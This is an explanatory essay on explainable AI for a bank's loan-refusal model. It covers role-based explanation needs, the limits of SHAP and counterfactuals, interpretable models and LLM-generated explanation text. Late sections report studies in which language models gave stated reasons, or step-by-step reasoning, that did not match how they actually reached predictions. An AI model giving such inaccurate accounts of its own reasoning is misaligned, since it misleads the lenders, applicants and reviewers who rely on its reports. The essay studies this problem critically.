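The interviews suggest that people in different jobs need different explanations. Nimmo's experiment, however, found that users are much alike, and Chakraborty's found that format had no effect. These results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Nimmo's participants differed in age and personality but all had the same task, checking comments, whereas the people described in the interviews have different tasks. A data scientist has to repair the loan model, and the head of lending has to decide whether to use it. Their tasks would differ even if they had the same age and personality.

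An experiment with one task also can't reveal differences between jobs. Suppose researchers showed the refused applicant's attributions to a data scientist and the head of lending, then asked which two inputs had raised the score most. Both could correctly answer debt and dependents, but the data scientist still wouldn't know whether the dependents column was faulty, or the head of lending whether the cut-off was profitable. The test covered neither question, so equal scores wouldn't show that they needed the same explanation.

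The experiments also give a reason to be careful with interviews, which record only the needs people state. Nimmo's participants were poor judges of their own understanding, and Ehsan's were impressed by numbers they couldn't interpret. Researchers who sort their interviews by job may also notice differences between jobs more easily than needs that several jobs share. Hoffman's team sorted the same statements by both topic and role, which may be why it found so much overlap.

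Both kinds of study can be right, because different jobs raise different questions, but among people with the same question, personal traits and the explanation's format seem to matter little. Neither kind has shown that people do better with an explanation designed for their role than with a good one designed for someone else.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether the job or the task matters more. Researchers would recruit data scientists and lending managers and ask everyone to find the fault in the dependents column and to choose a cut-off. For each task, half of each group would see feature attributions and the other half would see a table of defaults and profits at different cut-offs. If both groups found the fault more often with the attributions and chose better cut-offs with the table, the task would matter more than the job. If lending managers did badly with attributions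 even when looking for the fault, their knowledge would matter too. Repeating the experiment with decisions from before and after release would test the effect of the lifecycle stage.

### What a job title is still good for

Until someone runs such an experiment, job title is a reasonable basis for a first guess at what explanation a person needs. Most heads of lending will never debug a model, and most data scientists will never have to justify a refusal to a customer. Using job titles is also quicker than asking every employee about their knowledge and aims.

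A person's position also determines what they have the authority to do, which Suresh's framework doesn't cover. A credit analyst and the head of lending might know the same things and both want the bank to refuse fewer good customers. But only the head of lending can change the cut-off, so only they can act on a table of profits at different cut-offs. The law also assigns rights and duties by position. A refused applicant is entitled to the reasons regardless of how much they know about lending.

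The guess needs checking, though, and the bank could do most of this by asking each person what they will decide or do with the explanation, whom they will have to explain it to, and what they already know about lending and models. The two product managers would answer the last question differently, and the team could then add the background each of them lacks. The questions would be worth repeating when someone's responsibilities change.

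For larger groups, such as all loan officers or all applicants, a survey may be more practical. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire that measures how well a group thinks it understands each input to a model. They refined and tested it with 1,440 participants. In their example of a loan refusal, "income" is easy to understand but "character" is ambiguous. Before training a model, a data scientist could use the results to choose inputs that the audience understands.

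The questionnaire relies on people's opinion of their own understanding, which was almost unrelated to their actual understanding in Nimmo's experiment. The bank could add a question that has a right answer, such as how much someone earning $40,000 a year with a debt ratio of 38% spends on repaying debts. Anyone who can't work out that the answer is $15,200 will need an explanation of the debt ratio first, whatever their job.

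## Whether one explanation output can serve every role

A bank would save a lot of work if it could explain a refusal once and send everyone the same explanation. People who hope for this may have any of three claims in mind:

- Everyone can use the same output, such as the attributions of +5, +8 and +8.
- Everyone can use the same method, such as SHAP, even if each person receives a different output from it.
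- The bank can produce everyone's explanation from one underlying record of the model, its data and its test results.

The claim about a shared record concerns how a bank stores information, so it could be true even if no single output or method suits everyone.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* against a single output for every audience. Detail that helps a developer may overwhelm an end user, while a simplified version may not satisfy a regulator. In one example, a refused applicant receives a list of the 100 most important inputs, but a counterfactual would have shown that another $200 of income was enough for approval. The paper argues from examples, but simple arithmetic can show whether an output contains the information a person needs.

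### Same attributions, different advice

Suppose a second bank uses this model:

Risk score = 40 − 0.5 × (income in $1,000s − 50) + 2 × (debt ratio in % − 34) + 4 × (dependents − 1)

At the second bank, debt counts twice as much and the average applicant has a debt ratio of 34%. The refused applicant's ratio of 38% is 4 points above that average, so debt again adds 2 × 4 = 8 points to the score. Both banks therefore get attributions of +5, +8 and +8 and a score of 61, and both refuse anyone who scores 50 or more.

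| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution for debt | +8 | +8 |
| Effect of one percentage point of debt | 1 | 2 |
| Cut in the debt ratio needed for approval | Just over 11 points | Just over 5.5 points |
| Cut in yearly repayments | More than $4,400 | More than $2,200 |

An applicant at the first bank who made only the smaller cut would still score about 55, and the bank would refuse the loan again.

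The attribution is the weight multiplied by the distance from the average, so nobody can recover the weight from the attribution alone. If the banks also published their averages, the applicant could divide the second bank's attribution of 8 by the distance of 4 to get its weight of 2. This works because both models are linear, but it fails for an applicant whose debt ratio is exactly average, because the attribution is then zero whatever the weight.

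The head of lending has a similar problem. In the first bank's test, 35 of the 700 approved borrowers defaulted and the bank made $59,500. Suppose another 700 borrowers have the same incomes, debts and dependents, so every score and attribution is the same as before, but 50 of them default because employers are laying people off. The bank earns $195,000 from the 650 who repay and loses $200,000 on the 50 who default, so it loses $5,000 overall.

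A single output therefore can't serve both the applicant and the head of lending. A single method might still serve both with different outputs, since Shapley values can divide up quantities other than a score, such as a change in the model's performance. That might help the head of lending, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that Shapley values would help the applicant.

### What an attribution can't tell the applicant

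In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate curve for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

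The theorem assumes that the input can vary smoothly around the applicant's value and that some people in the comparison group have values further away. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and vary freely elsewhere, as reasonably sized neural networks can.

Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether a little more debt would raise or lower the score. The theorem sets this limit:

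specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of recognising a model in which the score rises, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising one in which it falls, each for the hardest model of its type. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so the attribution can't guarantee a better result than guessing.

For example, suppose half of a bank's applicants have a debt ratio of 22% and half have 38%. The first model adds the ratio minus 30 to an applicant's score, which is −8 points for the first group and +8 for the second. A second model adds the same points at 22% and 38%, but its contribution peaks at 36% and then falls by one point per percentage point up to 40%. The average contribution is zero in both models, so the attribution at 38% is +8 in both. But cutting the ratio from 38% to 36% lowers the score by 2 points in the first model and raises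 it by 2 in the second.

No bank would want the second curve, but an opaque model could learn it from a few unusual borrowers. The bank could require that the score never falls as debt rises. The advice would then never be to take on more debt, but the requirement wouldn't determine how much debt the applicant has to pay off.

A positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the score. Even in the original loan model, income has an attribution of +5, but earning more lowers the score. Values near zero are just as easy to misread, because they don't necessarily mean the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry rules had no effect on the survival results.

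The theorem concerns the worst case, so the researchers also tested ordinary neural networks. They trained ten on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether the output would rise or fall and at finding the inputs that mattered. On data in tables, LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better, but not consistently. The networks were small, so the results may not apply to every bank's model.

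None of this makes SHAP wrong about how the applicant's score differs from the average, which is what it is designed to explain. To find the debt ratio the applicant needs, the bank can rerun the model with ratios of 37%, 36% and so on. At the first bank, the twelfth run would show that 26% is low enough. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing, but it can take a lot of computation. In their example with ten inputs, reliably detecting a small effect takes about 20,000 runs.

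*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further and collects cases in which even exactly calculated SHAP scores are misleading. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across equally good models. One solution is to give correlated inputs a joint attribution, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes. The bank could do this for income and debt ratio, but the applicant would no longer know which one to change.

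### Why counterfactuals can't replace everything else

Counterfactuals also have a limit as a single method for everyone, even though they come from the kind of search the applicant needs. Good advice should point to a change that is within the applicant's reach and gets the loan approved. It should also be robust, meaning that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no method that gives each person a single piece of advice can do both.

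The conditions are mild. People can change their inputs only by a limited amount, what they want depends only on the model's output, and the range of possible inputs is wider than that amount. The problem can occur even with one input and a simple curve.

Suppose a lender offers unsecured loans of up to $5,000 and secured loans from $15,000, and refuses everything in between. The easiest way to get approval is to ask for $4,900 less for a person who requested $9,900, and $4,900 more for a person who requested $10,100. Their requests differ by $200, but they get opposite advice. If the advice changed gradually from "less" to "more", someone in the middle would be told to change nothing, and the lender would refuse them again.

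Fokkema and colleagues think that advice that works should take priority over robust advice. Most applicants would probably agree, but a product manager who has to defend two contradictory letters might not. The conflict disappears if the approved cases form a region without gaps or dents, as they do in the original loan model, because every refused applicant then has a single nearest point of approval. Adding a squared input or using a decision tree can bring the conflict back. Another solution is to list several options, so that both customers see "less" and "more". Showing two counterfactuals also helped people in the internship experiment.

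Reviewers have a different reason to want more than a counterfactual. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a simpler set, meaning one whose models are less able to fit random noise. By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth models in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. Counterfactuals become informative if the reader also knows that the model's output can't change too sharply, and SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow.

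An applicant who learns that a debt ratio of 26% would have been enough for approval can use this fact without knowing anything else about the model. An auditor can't infer from it how the bank would treat someone with 25%, because a complicated model might still refuse that person. The same counterfactual can therefore be valuable to the applicant and nearly worthless to the auditor. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that counterfactual explanations, in their current form, would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

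### The case for a model that people can read

If explanations are informative only about simple models, a bank might do better to use a simple model and let people read it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her proposal is also the strongest case for using a single explanation mechanism for every role, because the model itself would be the explanation.

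Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model perfectly, a bank could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell which applicants those are.

Simple models have practical advantages too. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin describes a three-rule model, based on age, sex and past offences, that was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms with 130 entries will contain an error, but only about 3% of those with three. People can also see what a simple model leaves out. A loan officer who knows that the formula ignores savings can consider them separately.

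The loan formula shows how much one readable model can do. Multiplied out, the two banks' models are:

- First bank: 31 − 0.5 × income + 1 × debt ratio + 4 × dependents
- Second bank: −7 − 0.5 × income + 2 × debt ratio + 4 × dependents

The attributions were identical, but anyone can see that these formulas treat debt differently. The first bank's staff and customers could use its formula to answer some of their questions:

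| Question | Who asks | Answer from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| How heavily do dependents count? | Data scientist | One counts as much as 4 percentage points of debt |
| How low must my debt ratio be? | Applicant | Below 27% |
| What if the debt on file is wrong and the ratio is really 26%? | Loan officer | The score is 49, so approve the loan |
| Can more debt ever lower the score? | Reviewer | No |
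| Who filled in the blanks for dependents, and how? | Data scientist and reviewer | None |
| What does a wrong approval cost? | Head of lending | None |

The formula answers the applicant's question completely, if the bank is willing to publish it. The data scientist learns the weight given to dependents, but has to check the loan records to see whether it is a mistake. The last two questions concern the data and the consequences of decisions, which are not part of any model, readable or not. Rudin's proposal therefore removes the need for many separate explanations, but the bank still needs documentation and test results.

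### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models are always less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data made a bigger difference.

The best evidence on loans comes from Rudin's own team. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) used about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 inputs. They divided the inputs into bands and built a readable model that adds up points. It was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the best opaque model trained on the same bands. No model reached 71% with the original inputs, so preparing the data mattered more than the choice of model. An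 earlier paper on the model, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), leaves open whether other financial data need an opaque model.

In broader comparisons, opaque models tend to lead. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets, with linear models as a baseline. Boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, still performed well, but the best neural networks matched or beat them once the researchers had tuned the networks and combined several versions of each. The models are ranked by Elo rating, where a 400-point lead over another model means an expected win in about 91% of comparisons between the two. But Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not on how much more accurate it is, so a bank can't tell from them how many more defaults an opaque model would prevent.

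Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. The leading ones now include tabular foundation models, which train on large numbers of artificial tables and then predict from a new table's labelled examples without further training. The TabArena researchers set the rating of a random forest with default settings, an older opaque model, at 1,000. By late 2026, a rating of 1,676 earned only eleventh place out of 99, according to *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

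Some readable models are not linear. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a learned curve for each input and can include selected pairs of inputs. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM ranked above XGBoost, a popular opaque model, on a collection of datasets where the task was to predict a number. The paper also uses foundation models to find combinations of inputs worth adding to a readable model, so a bank could learn from an opaque model without using it for decisions. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on complicated combinations of inputs.

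There may be no readable model that is best for every bank. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and one other method did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two groups, such as people who will and won't repay. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

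For these reasons, Rudin's more modest proposal seems more useful for a bank. It would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The product manager could then work out how many defaults and lost customers the difference in accuracy amounts to.

### How readable a larger model is

Rudin judges a model's size by the rule of thumb that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. The loan model's three inputs are well within this limit. Chen's 23 inputs exceed it, so the team grouped them into ten smaller scores, each with its own table of points. If a model also used pairs of these inputs, there would be 253 possible pairs. One of the 23 inputs is an outside risk estimate, so a person can see how many points it adds but not where the estimate came from.

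Even though Chen and colleagues set out to build a fully readable model, they didn't expect everyone to read all of it. They also explained it with similar past cases, a list of the four most important factors, and short rules that summarise the model's behaviour. From one rule, a person can learn that the model also predicted high risk for all 700 earlier applicants who met the same conditions. This pattern is true, but it isn't how the model calculated the score.

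Some large models are easy to read one case at a time. A decision tree might have hundreds of branches, but each applicant follows only one path through it. An applicant could read that path in a minute, while a reviewer would have to check the whole tree. A model's readability therefore depends partly on how much of it a person needs to read.

Whether one explanation can serve every role also depends on whether people read it correctly. In Kaur's 2024 experiment, practitioners did hardly any better with charts of a readable model than with SHAP charts. Chen's model won an award from the credit-scoring company FICO, whose experts evaluated it, but they didn't test whether loan officers or applicants understand it. A better test would give people in each role scorecards with 3, 10 and 30 inputs and measure how many of their own questions they could answer.

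### How far the argument reaches large language models

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables in which every column means something. For images, where a single pixel means very little, she suggests building a step that people can understand into the neural network. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from its training images. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on. The comparisons are part of the network's actual calculation, but a person still can't follow how the network calculates that two heads look alike.

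Rudin's proposal to ban opaque models wherever an equally good readable one exists would not affect chatbots built on large language models, because no readable model performs as well.

The argument still applies to choosing tasks for a language model. If the bank wanted one to assess loan applications, it should first compare its results with a scorecard's, since income, debt and dependents already fit in a table. The bank could also let the scorecard decide and have the language model write only the letter. Staff or simple software could then check each number in the letter against the scorecard's formula, though nobody could read the language model to find out why it produced a misleading phrase.

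## Systems that give each role its own view of the same model

No single explanation of the loan model answers everyone's questions, so the bank has to produce several. If each department produced its own, the data scientist could be studying last month's version of the model while the applicant received advice based on this month's. Researchers have therefore designed systems that generate every explanation from the same model, and sometimes from the same stored records.

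| Design | What the bank stores | Who asks | What comes back | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | The model and many explanation methods | A data scientist or designer, often for someone else | The output of a method that suits the question | Test the output against the model |
| Progressive disclosure | A summary and the details behind it | Any reader who wants more | The summary, then details on request | Compare the summary with the details |
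| Maintained record | Past inputs and outputs, with rules that reproduce them | Anyone with access | An answer to that person's question | Trace the answer to stored cases |
| Transparency levels | A required level for each group | A buyer or assessor | A list of what each group must be able to find out | Inspect the system against the list |
| Conversation | The model, its data and explanation software | The person with the question | An answer in ordinary language | Repeat the calculation |
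| Generated text | A chart or a set of attributions | Nobody has to ask | A paragraph beside the chart | Compare each statement with the chart and the model |

### Matching questions to methods

IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit includes many explanation methods and a guide to choosing between them. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes some of the choices: whether to explain the data or the model, whether to explain one case or the model's overall behaviour, and whether to take the explanation from the model itself or from a simpler stand-in model. A data scientist can make these choices, but a product manager may not know what a stand-in model is or why it matters.

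The question bank that Liao and Varshney describe starts from what people ask. It came out of interviews with 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications, and contains more than 50 questions in nine categories, each with suitable methods. Applied to the loan model, the categories might look like this:

| Question | Who might ask | Suitable explanation | Answer for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
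| How does the model work overall? | Reviewer | Global explanation | The formula |
| Why this result? | Data scientist | Feature attribution | +5, +8 and +8 |
| Why not a different result? | Loan officer | Contrast with an approved case | A similar applicant who got the loan had less debt |
| How could I get a different result? | Applicant | Counterfactual | A debt ratio below 27% |
| What could change without affecting the result? | Loan officer | Range of values | Any debt ratio of 27% or more |
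| What if one input changed? | Product manager | Another run of the model | With an income of $48,000, the score is 57 and the bank still refuses |
| How well does the model perform? | Head of lending | Test results | 5% of approved borrowers defaulted |
| What data did it learn from? | Reviewer | Documentation | Past loans, with some blanks filled with a 3 |
| What does the output mean? | New loan officer | Documentation | A score of 50 or more means refusal |

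A team first collects questions from future users. Designers and data scientists then choose the methods together and revise the design as they test it. Explanation software can't answer the last three questions. Liao and Varshney recommend FactSheets and model cards for those. A bank that bought only explanation software would therefore have little to offer the head of lending.

The table's right-hand columns shouldn't limit which explanations each role can see. Liao and Varshney report an experiment with a model that predicted reoffending. In that experiment, contrastive explanations, which describe what would have to differ for a defendant to count as low-risk, were effective at revealing that the model treated similar people of different races differently. A reviewer may therefore need the kind of explanation that the table lists for the applicant.

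Choosing a suitable method also doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. LIME and SHAP are both suited to the question "why this result?" but can disagree, so the data scientist still has to check the output against the model.

### From summary to detail

Progressive disclosure means showing people a simple summary first and giving them details later or on request. Liao and Varshney recommend it because people who lack time or motivation tend to go by first impressions instead of working through an explanation. For the refused loan, the layers could be:

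1. The score was 61 and the limit is 50. The bank used an income of $40,000, a debt ratio of 38% and three dependents.
2. Compared with the average applicant, debt and dependents each added 8 points and income added 5.
3. The full formula, the version of the model and the results of changing each input.

The applicant might stop after the first layer, the loan officer after the second and the data scientist after the third. All three would be reading about the same calculation, so the officer could answer the applicant's questions without switching to a different explanation.

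The first layer needs the most care because many people will never open the others, so it includes the applicant's recorded details. Someone whose debt ratio is really 26% can spot the error there immediately, but probably wouldn't look for it two layers down. Liao and Varshney also cite a study in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. The people who most need the second layer may therefore be the least likely to open it.

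Progressive disclosure works well for people who have the same question but different amounts of time or knowledge. The head of lending has a different question, so the bank needs a separate starting page for that role.

### One maintained record

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* proposes keeping a permanent record of a model's behaviour and deriving every explanation from it. The idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory has to agree with everything observed, but doesn't have to describe a hidden reality behind the observations. In the same way, the record must reproduce every output seen so far, without any claim to reveal the model's "real" reasoning. It has five parts:

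- **Observations:** the model's inputs and outputs, and any extra measurements such as feature attributions.
- **A type of readable model:** for example, sets of rules.
- **Procedures:** one for building the readable model and one for updating it.
- **The current readable model:** it has to agree with every stored observation.
- **Documentation:** enough for an outsider to check, use and maintain the record.

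The researchers built such a record for a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of edible sea snail, into three age groups from seven measurements. Their software processes one snail at a time:

1. It stores the measurements and the network's prediction.
2. It runs LIME and picks up to three measurements that did most to support the prediction.
3. It looks for a rule that gives a range for each of these measurements and predicts the same age group. If the snail fits one, the software moves on.
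4. If the snail doesn't fit, the software widens a rule or creates a new one. If the snail fits a rule with the wrong age group, the software breaks up that rule and reassigns the snails in it.
5. If two snails match on all the chosen measurements but the network gave them different age groups, three measurements aren't enough. The software then allows a fourth and rebuilds the rules from the stored observations.

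After 4,177 snails, the record contained only 20 rules, and 187 snails (4.5%) had required a change. People can query the record for the rule that covers a particular snail, the nearest rule with a different prediction, or a map of which measurements matter for which snails. The researchers imagine developers, fish-farm staff, auditors and wholesalers all using the same record.

The software changes the rules until they agree with every stored case, so that agreement doesn't show that the rules will hold for new applicants. Suppose the bank's record contained a rule that it refuses people with incomes of $35,000 to $50,000, debt ratios of 30% to 40% and two to four dependents. This could be true of every past applicant in those ranges, but a new applicant with an income of $50,000, a debt ratio of 30% and two dependents would score 44 and get the loan. The software would correct the rule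 once it processed that application, but anyone who had relied on the rule before then would have been wrong. The bank should therefore check important answers by running the model.

A record can also describe a poor model perfectly. The abalone network was right about only 64% of the snails held back for testing, but its 20 rules don't show this. To show the head of lending how accurate its model is, the bank would have to add information about who repaid. The rules also depend on LIME, and if LIME picked different measurements on a second run, the same snail could fall under a different rule.

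The example shows that researchers can build and update such a record for a small model. It didn't include any of the imagined users, so we don't know whether an auditor would learn more from the record than from running the model directly.

### Transparency levels for each group

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards, took a different approach in its standard P7001. It specifies what each group should be able to find out, and leaves the method to the developer. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the groups are end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each has its own scale. For end users the levels are:

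| Level | What the end user can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | General information about how the system works |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about particular cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the person's needs and situation |

In the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, doctors should get levels 1 to 4. Accident investigators instead need a recorder that logs what the system did, like an aircraft's black box.

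Levels like these are useful in a contract. The bank's product manager could require a supplier to provide level 4 for loan officers, then test this by asking what would happen if the applicant's debt ratio were 26%. But the five groups don't include product managers or business owners, so the bank would have to write its own requirements for the head of lending.

The levels also don't measure whether the answers are true. A system could reach level 3 by answering every "why?" with an invented reason. Winikoff and colleagues therefore propose a scoresheet that records how reliable the explanations are and what the developers did to make them reliable. It also records whether an explanation includes the system's confidence and how far the explanation applies. For example, salary might be the deciding factor in a loan only while the applicant's debts stay within a certain range.

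They tried the scoresheet on six systems. When recommending activities for tourists, ChatGPT could answer many kinds of question about its suggestions, but there was no information on whether the answers reflected its actual reasons. By contrast, a service robot's log contained the real reasons for its actions, but developers had to put the explanations together by hand. The scoresheet shows this difference clearly, though so far only its creators have used it. They chose not to sort it by group because Hoffman's interviews had shown that people often take on several roles.

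### Asking a model questions in conversation

Most people would find it easier to ask a question than to choose an explanation method. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people ask questions about a model in conversation. One component interprets the question, a second produces the explanation, and a third presents the conversation. If a loan officer asked what the score would be with an income of $48,000, such a system could run the loan model and answer 57.

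The researchers tested TalkToModel with healthcare workers, using a model that predicts disease, and with machine-learning professionals. Of the healthcare workers, 73% agreed they would use it over existing systems, and 85% of the professionals agreed it was easier to use. These figures measure people's preferences, not how much they learned. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites TalkToModel as evidence that conversation can also improve people's performance on tasks, but points out that such systems assume people know what to ask. For example, an applicant who doesn't realise that dependents affect the score won't ask about them.

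*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-level framework that gives language models a larger role. At the first level, software produces technical explanations and adds knowledge of the field. At the second, people with some expertise question and refine these explanations. At the third, a language model puts them into everyday language for end users and society. The paper illustrates this with invented loan refusals, for which GPT-4 wrote the replies.

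Two of these replies show what can go wrong. In the first, an applicant with an income of $28,000 asks about earning more. The reply suggests that at around $50,000 the contribution from income might rise to zero or above, and only then offers to run a simulation. The attributions in the example cover only an income of $28,000, so the $50,000 figure seems to be a guess. The system should have run the model before suggesting a figure.

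In the second example, the bank uses a decision tree that approves anyone with a credit score of at least 600 who either earns more than $40,000 or has worked for at least two years. The refused applicant has a credit score of 580 and six years of work, so reaching 600 would be enough to get the loan. The reply is less informative than the tree itself, because it promises only "full evaluation" at 600 and adds general advice about paying bills on time that isn't in the tree.

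Bello and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and say it still needs testing. But the examples suggest that every number in such a system's replies should come from a calculation the software has already done.

### Feeling that one understands

The simplest way to use a language model is to have it write a paragraph under a chart. Truss and colleagues tested this with 128 people, who rated seven explanation charts about subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. The researchers varied which version came first.

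When people had the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their ratings rose slightly more, so careless answers don't explain the result.

The experiment didn't test whether anyone understood the charts better. Someone who misread a chart could still have given the top rating. This is a serious possibility because participants in Kaur's and Nimmo's earlier experiments were poor judges of their own understanding. Liao and Varshney also cite a study of a nutrition app in which explanations with no useful information received about as much trust as real ones. If Truss and colleagues had also shown people some fluent but empty text, we would know how much of the improvement came from the content of the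 real text.

The text did more than explain the charts, because the researchers had instructed the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The paragraph about circuit boards stated that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Some of the extra trust may have come from reading about such improvements.

The gains were largest among people who used explanation tools less often. They may have had more to learn or been more easily impressed. Almost all the increase in trust went together with the increase in people's sense of understanding, so where that sense was mistaken, the trust probably was too. Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension questions and error-finding tasks in future. For the loan model, one good question would be whether the applicant would get the loan with a debt ratio of 30%.

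### Fluent text that misstates the model

Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's attributions and the model writes this letter: "Your debt ratio of 38% is above the average of 30%, which added 8 points to your score. Reducing it to the average would qualify you for the loan." The first sentence is correct, but the second is false, even though it seems to follow from the first. With a debt ratio of 30%, the score would be 53 and the bank would still refuse the loan.

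An explanation of this kind can fail because the attributions misrepresent the model or because the text misdescribes the attributions. Here the attributions were exact, but the text described them incorrectly.

Some developers try to prevent this by giving the language model less to do. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) has the language model put the scores from methods such as SHAP into words and does not let it offer its own reasons for a prediction. This rules out some invented reasons, but the loan letter also began as a translation of scores. Twenty people tested the software and rated it well, but the researchers had not yet added the generated text.

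Quality checks can also end before the explanation is written. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, measure how closely the SHAP values add up to the model's output, then pass a summary to a language model. For the refused loan, 40 + 5 + 8 + 8 = 61, which is a perfect result, but it would be the same whatever the letter said.

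The bank could catch this error by having software pick out every change that a letter recommends and run the model on each one. A debt ratio of 30% gives 53, so the letter would fail this check. The check wouldn't catch a letter that left out something important.

Checking an explanation is harder when the language model also makes the prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such a model produces its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without any information about how it reached the prediction. Both can also change between runs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a persuasive explanation can hide faults such as reliance on coincidental patterns, and that researchers still have no settled way to measure faithfulness.

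AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, looked for this problem in lending. They had three small open models estimate the chance that borrowers on the LendingClub platform would repay, based on 21 inputs. They also asked each model whether each input would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all, and compared the answers with SHAP values for 250 loans.

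All three models answered that a higher debt ratio makes repayment less likely. But for one of them, Gemma-2-9B, the SHAP values suggested that high debt ratios counted in the borrower's favour. A lender who relied on the stated reason would have misunderstood how the model treated borrowers with high debt ratios.

The study can't show how common such mismatches are. According to the abstract, the explanations often fail to match the SHAP values, but according to the results section, which sets out the comparison for only two inputs, they often do match. The question was also general, so a model can answer from common knowledge that debt is bad for repayment, without reporting anything about its own predictions. The SHAP values were estimated from few samples, which may account for some of the mismatch. All three models are also far less capable than those a bank could use now.

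Written reasoning isn't a reliable check either. Some models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, but AlMarri and colleagues cite a study by Turpin and colleagues that found such explanations can be misleading. A reviewer who read only the reasoning could therefore miss what led to the prediction.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic about models' explanations of themselves and proposes a way to test them. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model would answer a slightly different question. If observers predict better with the explanation, it contains information about the model. The bank could test its letters the same way. People who believed the false letter would predict that a debt ratio of 30% leads to approval, and they would be wrong. But a letter could pass the test on questions about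 debt without mentioning that dependents also affect the decision.

### Three true summaries that mislead together

Omissions are a particular problem when each role gets its own explanation, because nobody sees what the others have read. Suppose the bank's software produces these summaries of the same refusal:

| Reader | Summary | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | With a debt ratio of 26%, you would have got the loan. | The score would have been 49. |
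| Head of lending | Having three dependents doesn't lead to refusal by itself. | With an average income and debt ratio, the score is 48. |
| Reviewer | Compared with the average parent, dependents added the fewest points. | They added 4, income 8 and debt 9. |

An applicant with the same income and debt but no dependents would have scored 49 and got the loan. None of the summaries includes this, and a reviewer checking how the bank treats parents needs to know it. If these three people met to discuss the case, they would probably agree that debt was the reason for the refusal and that family size hardly mattered.

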